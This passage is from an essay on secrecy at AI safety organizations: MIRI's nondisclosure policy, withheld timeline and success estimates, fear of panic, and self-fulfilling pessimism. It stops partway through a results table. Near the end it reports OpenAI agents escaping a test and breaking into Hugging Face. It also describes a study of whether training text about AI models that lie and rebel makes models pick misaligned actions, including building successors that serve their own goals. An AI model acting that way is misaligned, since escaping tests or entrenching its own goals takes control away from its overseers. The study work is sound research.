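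The policy also cost outsiders a way to check on MIRI. Garrabrant had publicly predicted how much progress Agent Foundations would make in 2018 in each of five areas. On his scale, 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest. The published work fell short of his prediction in three areas and matched it in two:

| Area of research | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
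| Embedded world-models (how a system can represent a world that contains it) | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (how a system can hand tasks to a successor it can trust) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of a system from working against the whole) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

MIRI warned that these scores were a poor guide to its overall progress because so much of its research was now private. A reader couldn't tell from them whether the research had gone badly or had gone well but stayed private. MIRI registered no predictions for 2019, saying it was too hard to predict what it would disclose.

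### The 2017 research "largely failed"

For two years, outsiders could follow the 2017 research mainly through MIRI's descriptions of its own progress. In its review of 2018, MIRI called that progress "steady and significant" and in line with its high expectations, though slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it again reported steady progress but said the concrete results were disappointing. In December 2020, MIRI published Soares's judgement that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

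MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) used milder wording. It reported that MIRI had made "less concrete progress than we expected" and was scaling back the work. Both statements were accurate, and the newsletter directed readers to the full update, but someone who read only the newsletter might have thought the setback was smaller than it was.

Some of the project's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project and others moved to new experiments. Soares did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory.

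Secrecy may have made the failure more likely or delayed its discovery, depending on why the project failed. If the theory was wrong, an outside mathematician who saw it in 2018 might have found the flaw and saved MIRI two years. Publishing would have helped less if the problem was simply too hard. Most ambitious research fails whether or not it is published along the way, so the failure alone is weak evidence about the policy. But Soares had predicted that the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's research, and he gave up on the project partly because it was moving too slowly. This is some evidence against his prediction, although nobody knows how fast the same team would have worked in the open.

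MIRI announced that the project had failed but did not disclose what its researchers had tried. The argument that half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders is much weaker after a well-funded team has worked on them for three years. Another researcher could benefit from knowing which approaches had failed, even if the unfinished theory was no use to her. The possible danger remained a reason for silence, because some of the theory's inventors still hoped to rescue it, and someone else might have made it work. Writing a useful account would also have taken time that MIRI wanted to use to find a better plan.

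MIRI published other research in 2020. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one has considered may be wrong. But most of MIRI's other research programs were also undisclosed by default, and MIRI told readers that its public work was "unrepresentative" of the whole.

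The policy affected some people much less than others. One researcher with MIRI funding said it made no direct difference to them. They published most of their work and did not pursue research that seemed likely to increase the risk. Someone who had worked on a private MIRI project wanted it to become less private over time. Once the team had ideas specific enough for others to criticize, they could get feedback by sharing only those ideas.

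### Secrecy between colleagues

MIRI also kept some research secret from its own staff. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, described her time there in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a training organization with close ties to MIRI. Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, when its leaders came to believe AGI might arrive soon. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them.

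According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to even ask each other what they were working on. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could put people in touch if their work overlapped. She also wrote that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when AGI might arrive because they thought seriously discussing the question could make it arrive sooner.

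The rule against asking spares researchers on secret projects from having to decline to answer, which could itself reveal that their work is secret. Suppose ten researchers share an office and three of them are on secret projects. If the other seven freely describe their work, anyone who declines to answer reveals that he is on a secret project.

But the rule hides very little, because an AI developer who learns that three people at MIRI have secrets still doesn't know what the secrets are. MIRI could instead have let researchers say "I'm on a secret project" and no more, as Conjecture later did. Defenders of stricter rules point out that military and intelligence agencies often conceal even the existence of projects from their own employees. Some researchers may also have found it easier to say nothing than to remember exactly what they were allowed to say. Neither point explains why MIRI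 needed to stop colleagues from asking, and the rule made it harder for them to discover that they could help each other.

Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him in several conversations. In a longer reply, which Taylor quoted when she answered it, he remembered the secrecy as starting with the researchers. Several wanted to do closed research, and they began to debate how much they should keep private. They agreed that a project's leader could keep its results and direction private, but it was harder to decide whether to reveal who was working on it, because one team naming its members might undermine another that wanted to hide its own. Soares recalled telling researchers to come to him if they were having trouble, because he wanted them to stop debating privacy and get back to work.

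Taylor answered that the idea might have come from researchers, but she specifically remembered hearing the rule announced from above at a meeting. She had thought the rule was bad enough to complain about, and MIRI might then have changed it. She said that not everyone remembered the rule, though Yudkowsky had recently not disputed that it once existed.

Both remember that people at MIRI worried about revealing who was on which project, and that Soares or another executive was the person to go to. They differ on whether MIRI's leaders imposed a firm rule or were trying to settle an argument among the staff. Both relied on memories about four years old, and neither quoted a written policy from the time. Taylor had left before Soares announced the 2018 policy, so her account covers how secrecy began at MIRI but not how the later policy worked from day to day.

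Taylor's experience is still relevant to the claim that secrecy frees people to think. She wrote that she worried for months about "whether I was destroying everything" by following certain lines of thought. Telling researchers that an idea may be too dangerous to mention to a colleague could make them more afraid to think about it, even if private discussion makes them more willing to speak. Taylor was also going through a mental health crisis in 2017, which she attributed partly to the atmosphere around MIRI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that she had left out the influence of a separate social circle, and she answered him in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Her distress makes her a poor guide to how most of her colleagues felt, but the evidence from private discussions also relied on what particular people said they had felt.

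Another former employee said that agreeing at 23 to work on a non-public project was really risky for one's own judgement. They added that people should sometimes take such risks, and that MIRI had known about the danger and made some effort to reduce it.

### From private research to public warnings

In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI was doing research and not outreach, partly because so many other people worried about AI were already doing outreach. Five years later MIRI reversed these priorities. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, wrote in a 2024 strategy update that its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI would support this by explaining its views to a broad audience, and research would probably be a lower priority than both.

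Bourgon's two reasons were that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and that the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon wrote that MIRI generally regarded candour as a good default, and his update included a dissent from a colleague who thought MIRI's greater long-run strength was research. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a staff member cited a book and its publicity campaign as evidence that MIRI could succeed at work it had never tried.

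This change removed much of the original case for withholding research. MIRI's staff now spent a great deal of time explaining themselves to outsiders, so it was hard for them to argue that this was a distraction. But publishing a MIRI result that could speed up AI would be just as dangerous in 2024 as in 2018.

MIRI's later releases fit this pattern. In 2021 and 2022 it published essays on its view of AI risk and conversations with researchers who disagreed with it. It also released a 2017 draft by Yudkowsky almost unedited, because some of the staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never managed a revision they were happy with. One staff member explained that MIRI had become less sure of the best way forward and thought more candid conversation across the field would help.

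MIRI was less open about its technical work. Around the time Bourgon took over, a staff member said outsiders knew so little about MIRI's research because MIRI "were/are keeping our work secret on purpose", and also because communicating is hard. MIRI did not announce an end to the policy in its 2020 or 2024 update, and it is unclear whether the policy ever formally ended. Neither update includes a technical account of the research MIRI began in 2017, so someone who wanted to try again would not learn from them what had gone wrong.

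## Withholding estimates of timelines and of success

MIRI's policy concerned research results, but an organization can also withhold estimates, such as a date for AGI or the odds that its own program will work. People in the field have given reasons for keeping estimates private that would not apply to a theorem or a piece of code. Withholding estimates does look harder to justify than withholding research results, because nobody can build anything with an estimate.

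### What a date can give away

Suppose Harrow's forecaster has said for years that AGI will arrive around 2045. Harrow's researchers then find that two known techniques work far better together than separately, and she changes her estimate to 2032. Even if she publishes only the new date, a rival learns that something changed her mind. If he also knows that Harrow spent the spring studying how AI systems store memories, he knows roughly which area of research to investigate.

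In 2019, a MIRI employee giving his personal view used the Space Shuttle to illustrate the problem. By his account, the American government said the Shuttle would save money, which was obviously untrue. The Soviets concluded that it must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready when the secret came out. He thought that if there had been a secret use, they could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't. But he said there was none. An unexplained timeline estimate could likewise send AI developers looking for a breakthrough that never happened.

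How much a rival can learn from a timeline estimate depends on who gives it and when. A stranger who says 2032 could have many reasons for choosing that year. A rival learns more when someone who sees unpublished results suddenly changes their estimate. Harrow could hide most of this information by publishing its estimate every January, whatever had happened that year, and rounding it to the nearest five years.

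### Deference and rumour

Another worry is that people will adopt an expert's number and stop thinking about the question. Experience with private timelines suggests secrecy can make this worse.

In December 2019 the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization close to MIRI, invited questions from the public. Someone asked whether the leaders of both organizations really had very short timelines and a high probability of doom. Another commenter replied that many well-informed people explicitly recommended against sharing information about timelines, and mentioned Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The reply is based on one person's memory of private conversations, and the commenter could not recall ever discussing timelines with anyone at the Center.

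MIRI had made some public statements about timelines. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that he seemed to be planning for between 8 and 40 years, though he insisted that nobody had good knowledge of the date. In 2017 MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought short timelines more likely, but that its researchers' combined estimate still gave a "medium-to-high probability" to there being no AGI by 2035. The person who had asked the question already knew about these statements and said they didn't sound like what people were saying privately.

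The commenter thought many people had short timelines mainly because they had seen their leaders become frightened. Suppose two people at a workshop have worked out a date and eight others have adopted it on trust. A newcomer who asks around finds ten people in agreement and may not realize that only two of them worked it out.

An organization can withhold its estimate so that outsiders don't defer to it, but its staff may still show alarm by changing jobs, no longer saving for retirement, or telling friends that time is short. Outsiders then defer to a rumour, which is even harder to check than a published forecast.

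### The "AI timelines scam"

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, made a harsher criticism in 2019. She described an AI organization that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and said many of its reasons were secret because revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. When she told a colleague about this, he called it a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

Taylor argued that this secrecy protected weak claims from criticism, and that people had financial reasons to make such claims because a project attracts more money if its goal seems close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The European Union gave it 1.3 billion euros. She called the result a scam, though she thought most of the people involved were fooling themselves rather than consciously lying.

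The MIRI employee who wrote about the Shuttle replied that scientists had once been right to keep quiet about whether nuclear weapons were possible. If he expected AGI soon because two technologies might work well together, saying so would make early AGI more likely, because someone might try combining them. He acknowledged that someone might already have tried the combination and found that it failed, and that if he kept quiet he would never hear about it. He thought private discussion would catch some of these mistakes.

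As a compromise, another participant suggested that a forecaster could publish her full range of dates and say what share of her reasoning she was withholding. For example, she might say that 30% of her confidence came from technical ideas she wouldn't discuss and 70% from historical trends, which she would explain. He also pointed out that secrecy is less valuable if the forecast is likely to be wrong, because developers can't use a mistaken idea. The MIRI employee mostly agreed.

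Taylor suggested a way to check the secret part. If Alice won't tell Bob her reasons, she can tell Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol can tell Bob whether the reasons are dangerous. This could work for a few people who know each other, but it would do little for a legislator who doesn't know Carol.

The nuclear comparison is persuasive when a forecast depends on a specific idea that nobody has tried, but much weaker when it depends on the falling price of computing or the growth of AI companies' budgets, which anyone can look up. Taylor was right that evidence an outsider can't see gives her little reason to believe a date, since an organization with poor evidence could make the same claim. But this doesn't show that the organization is wrong. Critics of her argument about incentives also pointed out that AI researchers had incentives in the opposite direction too, because many feared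 that excitement about AGI would end in disappointment and cost them their funding.

AI progress since 2019 has made short timelines look more plausible than Taylor judged them to be. One participant wrote six years later that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI had been broadly right. Even so, anyone who believed the organization in 2019 did so on trust, because they could not check its reasons.

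### Cotra's draft report

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) but tried to limit how it spread. She put the report and the computer model behind it in a folder that anyone could open, and asked readers not to share it widely in forms that lost the detail, such as a single graph on Twitter. Her numbers were still changing and might contain errors, and her conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

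Cotra wanted to know when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. For each year Y, her model compares the computation that training would require, R(Y), with the computation that the richest developer could buy, A(Y):

P(training is affordable in year Y) = P(R(Y) < A(Y))

A rises as computing gets cheaper and developers spend more. R falls as researchers find more efficient methods, and Cotra expected it to halve every two to three years. The hardest part was estimating how much computation training would have taken with 2020 methods. Cotra made six comparisons with biology and weighted each by roughly her probability that it described the route that needed the least computation.

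| Comparison | Weight |
|---|---|
| Training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs in 32 years of life | 5% |
| The AI does about as much computation per second as a brain, and learns from tasks lasting up to about 17 minutes | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting from 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting from 12 days to 32 years | 15% |
| The AI has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has units of information | 10% |
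| Training takes about as much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution | 10% |
| None of these would work | 10% |

These comparisons give very different answers. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra said the model's estimates of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. The model's median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could choose a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

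Someone who hears only "Open Philanthropy says 2050" may think that the date refers to AGI, or that nothing dramatic will happen before it, although Cotra gave transformative AI about an even chance of arriving earlier. When Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarized the work in the comments on *Draft report on AI timelines*, he respected Cotra's request by removing the graphs because they were easy to share. But he kept the median, which is even easier to share and, unlike a graph, doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is.

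People still associated the date with Open Philanthropy despite the request. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant agreed that, if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organization around 2020, they would be a median of about 30 years and about a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin". This participant had some private knowledge of the organization, so the description may well be accurate. They also recalled that Cotra's was the only one of the organization's reports with a median of about 30 years.

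Cotra's openness about her model had clearer benefits. Instead of accepting or rejecting her date as a whole, Shah could drop the genome comparison, which he found unconvincing, make a few other changes and get a median of about 2055. By 2026 the original forecast looked much too late, and the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) described a date around the 2050s as no longer plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that a reviewer with newer data found that Cotra had underestimated how fast developers' effective computing power would grow each year. If she had published only the date, he could not have said why it looked wrong.

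Some people think Cotra should not have published a date. In the discussion of *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one participant argued that an estimate with so many caveats could be useful in private but was a mistake to publish. They had faced the same choice with a report on the market for carbon fibre in cars, and had sometimes decided not to publish a number. Withholding a number is sensible if readers can manage without it. But people deciding whether to start a six-year doctorate on AI safety need some view of timelines, and without Cotra's report many would have relied on a rougher guess.

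### When an organization has no single view

An organization may also stay silent because it has no estimate of its own, as Cotra's disclaimer suggests. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, declined to give an "official organizational probability distribution" for how AI would turn out. He said that views within the company varied widely, that some were very pessimistic, and that they averaged out to something like treating all the possibilities as equally likely.

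An organization in this position can still publish what its staff think. Conjecture (2023) surveyed its employees about AGI and extinction in April, received 23 responses, and published the results in May.

Twenty-two people estimated the probability that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 70% and their mean was 59%. On another question, which also counted harm from people deliberately misusing AI, the median was 80% and the mean was 71%. Nobody gave less than 10% on either question.

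Eighteen people estimated when AGI would arrive, and their most common answers were 2030 and 2035. They had seen a forecast of 2031 on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, and Conjecture warned that this had probably influenced them. Their estimates became much less certain further into the future, and the years by which they thought AGI was 75% likely ranged from 2029 to 2300.

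The survey had other weaknesses. The questions about extinction had no deadline, so one person might have been thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years. Employees who consider extinction unlikely may also hesitate to say so to a company that campaigns about it. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, similarly suggested that knowing who ran it might have affected the answers. Still, Conjecture disclosed much about the range of opinion among its staff without having to agree on a single view. A reader of *Conjecture internal survey* encouraged other organizations to do the same.

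### The missing success estimate

Conjecture's survey did not ask how likely Conjecture was to succeed, but the answers put a limit on it. Suppose a program counts as successful only if it prevents the catastrophe. Its chance of success, S, can't then be greater than the chance that the catastrophe never happens. If D is the probability of catastrophe,

S ≤ 1 − D

An employee who put the risk of losing control at 70% could therefore give Conjecture's program at most a 30% chance of success. That 30% also had to include the chance that another team would solve the problem, that governments would stop AGI or that the danger was less serious than Conjecture believed, so her estimate for Conjecture alone might have been only 1%. The limit doesn't apply if success means only that a method works in the laboratory, because AI companies might not use it.

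Conjecture noted that the answers accounted for safety work, including its own, and would probably have been higher without that work, but it did not ask how much higher. If Harrow's staff put the risk at 70%, but at 72% if Harrow had never existed, a donor would learn that they expect their work to reduce the risk by two percentage points. That difference would help her more than p(doom), which mostly depends on things Harrow can't control.

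Organizations publish success estimates much less often than timelines, and the main reasons for hiding a timeline do little to explain why. A rival learns nothing about how to build AI from an estimate of 10%, although 90% might suggest that someone has found a method that works. Success is harder to define than a date, and a program may change direction before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. There is also no public forecast to compare a success estimate with, whereas Conjecture's staff could compare their dates with Metaculus. But organizations also obviously benefit from silence, since a low estimate may drive donors away and a high one will be embarrassing if the program fails.

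Yudkowsky came closer than most to giving a success estimate. In November 2021 MIRI published a partly redacted conversation he had that September with a group of mostly anonymous participants. He said that the situation looked extremely grim and that he saw no way to succeed through hard work alone. The best he could suggest was to prepare for some unexpected good news. He was talking about the whole field, not just MIRI, and he didn't give a percentage.

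His pessimism doesn't show that MIRI was hiding despair in 2018, when Soares wrote hopefully about its research. The two statements come from different people, and MIRI's main new project failed in between.

### What organizations publish now

People now discuss timelines publicly. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In April, forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the next few years. The same month, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, complained in *Enough about AI timelines* that people discussed timelines constantly because it felt like a game. She thought that small changes in a forecast should rarely change anyone's plans.

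Metaculus still publishes a forecast for the question that Conjecture used. In July 2026 the forecast was October 2032, close to the 2031 date that Conjecture's staff saw three years earlier.

People in AI safety also share their estimates of risk more freely. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed people due to attend, many of whom lead organizations in the field. The 59 who agreed to make their answers public gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. The results leave out anyone who didn't want their answers published, so readers can't tell whether those people are more or less worried.

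Estimates of success have not become as common. MIRI says alignment is not on track to be solved in time, but that is a judgement about the field, not a probability that MIRI's campaign for a halt will succeed. Conjecture has surveyed its staff's views on the danger, and Anthropic has forecast when powerful AI will arrive. Neither company, nor Coefficient Giving, appears to have published a probability that its own alignment program will work.

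## Fear of panic and of self-fulfilling pessimism

An organization that privately gives its own program a 10% chance of working may worry that saying so could cause public panic, lead its researchers to lose heart and leave, or even help bring about the failure it predicts. The evidence for each worry is different. Sociologists have studied panic for more than seventy years, while researchers have only recently tested whether gloomy writing about AI makes AI systems behave worse.

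### What people do when they hear a warning

The disaster sociologist Enrico Quarantelli concluded that panic is rare. In "The Nature and Conditions of Panic" (1954), he defined it as losing self-control and fleeing without regard for anyone else. People tend to panic only when they think they are about to be trapped, can still see a way out and expect no help. The audience in a burning theatre may panic if smoke is closing off the last exit, but miners behind a collapsed tunnel usually don't because they see no way out.

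Officials who issue warnings face disbelief more often than panic. Many people phone a relative, look out of the window or wait to see what the neighbours do before they believe a warning. An official who delays a flood warning for fear of panic takes away time that people need to make up their minds.

In "Elites and Panic" (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess pointed out that people almost always accuse the general public of panicking and hardly ever accuse those in charge. They argued that leaders can fear a panic, cause one, or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters. Many of the most frightening reports of violence in the city later turned out to be false or exaggerated. A director of an alignment organization who hides an estimate because she expects the public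 to panic could be making a similar mistake.

This research doesn't transfer perfectly to AI. Unlike a flood warning, which directs people uphill, a p(doom) of 10% gives them no action to take. Since nobody can run away from human extinction, Quarantelli's conditions for panic don't hold, and hopelessness seems a more likely reaction than flight. His work is also about crowds, and offers little evidence about the one unstable reader in many millions who might attack an engineer. An organization can reasonably choose its words with that person in mind, but anyone who gives the public a grave warning must do the same.

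### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but privately told him they were afraid.

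Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that current models did not threaten extinction, but that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one. He did not estimate the probability that Anthropic would succeed. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that a colleague, Samuel Marks, also backed Coxon, writing in a personal capacity.

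Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described the result as an "online panic", but did not report anyone fleeing, hoarding food or attacking anybody. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views, though a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. People who had never heard of p(doom) asked why companies were racing to build something their own staff thought might kill everyone. Some observers thought Hubinger had made a terrible blunder, and others suspected him of using fear to market Anthropic shortly before it sold shares to the public. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, called senators to a briefing on the dangers.

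"Alarm" is a better word for this than "panic". People learned that well-placed experts saw at least a one in ten chance of everyone dying, and they wanted to know why the work was continuing. As Axios noted, hardly anyone would board an aircraft with those odds. Listeners may still have misunderstood the number. An AI researcher who says 10% may mean mainly that she is very uncertain about a technology nobody has built yet, while someone used to safety statistics may think she has measured a failure rate. She can correct that misunderstanding only if she shares her estimate and explains it.

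Marketing is an unlikely motive for Coxon. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left after four months, before he had earned any of his shares. Marketing is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, but he also told investors in his reply that the company had no plan for its most important technical problem.

Most of the numbers were old. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, had put the risk of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The new part was Coxon's claim that insiders softened their views in public, with which a senior insider then bluntly agreed. If people learn that experts have been choosing reassuring words, they have reason to wonder what else they have not been told. Reticence may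 therefore have made the alarm worse.

The episode can't prove this, because people had other reasons to be frightened. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days before Coxon resigned, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website. His posts might have caused as much alarm even if everyone at Anthropic had spoken plainly for years.

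### When researchers lose heart

A person who hears that extinction is likely can stay calm and still conclude that her work is pointless. Suppose Harrow's program has a 30% chance of success if its thirty researchers stay and a 10% chance if they leave it to a few newcomers. Each researcher will stay only if she believes the chance is above 20%. Either estimate would then be self-fulfilling, because the researchers will stay if they all expect 30% and leave if they all expect 10%.

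If each researcher adds the same amount, and a fraction x of them stay, the chance of success is

S = 10% + 20% × x

A researcher who expects 18 of the 30 to stay puts the chance at 22% and stays too. If she expects only 12 to stay, she puts it at 18% and leaves, which gives her colleagues another reason to go. A gloomy remark from the director does little harm while everyone expects most of their colleagues to stay, but it could lead everyone to leave if they expect only slightly more than half to stay.

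The director has a better option than silence. She can say, "We have a 30% chance if we stay and a 10% chance if we leave." This is the whole truth, and it gives anyone who cares about the program a reason to stay. The damage would come from giving only the 10% figure, which is accurate only if people leave.

Silence also can't help unless the researchers' work really changes the odds. Suppose the fourth problem is hopeless, so the chance is 10% if everyone stays and 9% if they leave.

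| | Researchers expect 30% | Researchers expect 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Effort matters (30% if they stay, 10% if they leave) | They stay and are right | They leave and are right |
| Effort hardly matters (10% if they stay, 9% if they leave) | They stay and are wrong | They leave and are nearly right |

When effort hardly matters, no amount of confidence would raise the chance of success to 30%. If the director hides her doubts in that case, thirty people may spend years adding one percentage point to the chance when they could have added more elsewhere.

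The director may not know whether effort matters. Her researchers are the most likely to notice that a problem is hopeless, but they are less likely to say so if everyone is supposed to sound optimistic. Her job depends on the program, so she will be tempted to believe that it only needs better morale. When MIRI's leaders decided in 2020 that their main new project had largely failed, some staff moved on to other experiments. The staff would have had less reason to move if their leaders had kept acting confident.

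The 20% threshold is also odd, because someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should ask how much difference she can make rather than how likely success is. When effort matters, each of Harrow's researchers adds about two thirds of a percentage point to the chance of success, whether the total is 12% or 28%. A researcher should leave only if she could do more good elsewhere. But long odds do discourage people, so the threshold may describe how they behave even if it is a bad rule.

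### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He had already been very pessimistic in the conversation MIRI released the previous November, but the post was blunter. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, and that people should therefore concentrate on helping it die with slightly more dignity.

Despite the title, he wasn't telling anyone to stop working. He thought people would struggle to stay motivated if doubling humanity's chance of survival only moved it from 0% to 0%, after rounding. He proposed keeping score with the odds of survival instead. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity:

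dignity gained = log₂(odds after) − log₂(odds before)

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second improvement adds 17 percentage points rather than one. This scoring gives people in a desperate position something to work for, but it is a poor guide for someone who doesn't know how desperate the position is, because it treats the two improvements as equal.

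Yudkowsky also deliberately left readers some room to doubt that he meant his very blunt statement of despair. He published the post on April Fools' Day and ended it with an imaginary reader asking if it was all a joke. He answered that of course it was, then strongly hinted that it wasn't.

Many readers hated the framing. A pseudonymous commenter wrote in a popular reply that aiming for a dignified death felt like giving up, whatever the calculations showed. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, responded with a post called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs". In card games, a losing player's outs are the cards that could still let her win. She should assume that one of them is coming and play so that she wins if it does.

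Yudkowsky had warned against a habit that can look very similar to following Ladish's advice. People decide that everyone will die unless some hopeful assumption is true, so they plan as if it is. Then they find they need a second assumption, and a third. If each independently has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. Ladish's advice works well for a card player because she knows which cards are in the deck. Alignment researchers have to guess what their outs are, and they can easily imagine one that doesn't exist.

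Nobody seems to have counted how many people left the field because of the post, or how many worked harder. The angry replies came from readers who were upset but still cared enough to argue, and anyone who gave up probably didn't comment. Yudkowsky kept going, and he and MIRI later turned from research to campaigning for a halt. Harrow's researchers should likewise change plans if their effort hardly matters.

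### Beliefs that come true because people hold them

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his best-known example, a rumour spreads that a healthy bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank can't pay them all at once, and it fails. Joining the queue is sensible once others have done so, so this can happen even if no depositor panics or despairs.

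In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei made a similar charge against "doomerism", calling the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

Amodei argued in some detail that the pessimists' view is false. Many pessimists reason that an AI system with almost any goal will find power useful, so training will teach it to seek power, and it will eventually take power from humanity. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, AI models have a wide range of humanlike motives and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still considers misalignment a real risk, because models behave unpredictably in many other ways.

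He put the "self-fulfilling" part of the charge in brackets and didn't explain it there. He may have meant that people who feel doomed stop trying. He may also have meant that their extreme demands cause a backlash, since he went on to say that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable. Separately, he suggested that science fiction about rebellious AI could lead AI models to expect to rebel.

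The charge of self-fulfilling pessimism applies only to people who think doom is inevitable. MIRI's campaign for a halt would make little sense if nothing could prevent disaster. Like the Harrow director's "10% if we leave", the warning "We will probably die if we carry on" can persuade people to do something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". Telling pessimists that their belief could cause the disaster does pressure them to keep quiet, so Amodei needed to explain more clearly how the belief would cause it.

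Bensinger made the same charge against Amodei. Later in his essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would continue if the democracies stopped. Bensinger thought that pessimism about cooperation between the United States and China was a "much more classic example" of a belief that could easily be self-fulfilling.

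Whether Bensinger is right depends on what each country most wants. Suppose each country values a joint pause at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and pausing alone at 0. A country that thinks the other will pause with probability p expects 4p from pausing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, from racing, so it should pause if p is more than two thirds. If each country expects the other to race, both will race, although both would have preferred a joint pause. In this case Bensinger is right, and an AI company makes a race more likely by telling Washington that China will never agree to pause.

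Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5. Each country then does better by racing, even if it is certain that its rival will pause. Pessimism about a voluntary pause is correct in this case, and only inspections and penalties could change the outcome. Amodei seems to think this is the real situation, since he points to AI's enormous economic and military value and the lack of any way to enforce a deal. Bensinger agrees that a ban would be hard to achieve but thinks most people underrate the chance of one.

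Neither shows which set of numbers is more accurate. Even if Amodei is right about them, pessimism could still be partly self-fulfilling, because governments won't spend much to develop inspections for a treaty they consider impossible.

### Can pessimistic writing misalign an AI?

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then train it to behave like a helpful assistant. If much of the text about AI describes machines that lie and rebel, the model might learn to predict that an AI assistant would do the same, and behave that way itself. A warning about misaligned AI could then help cause misalignment, even if no human reader believed the warning.

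Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of this idea. They trained four small language models that differed mainly in the material about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text mixed with about 1% invented articles, papers and film plots in which an AI faces a temptation, and gives in to it in one model's documents but resists it in the other's.

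The researchers then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of situations. One situation, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, asked whether the model would design its successor to share its developers' goals or its own. This is how often the models chose the misaligned action before any assistant training:

| What the model read about AI | Situations the invented documents covered | Situations they did not cover |
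|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
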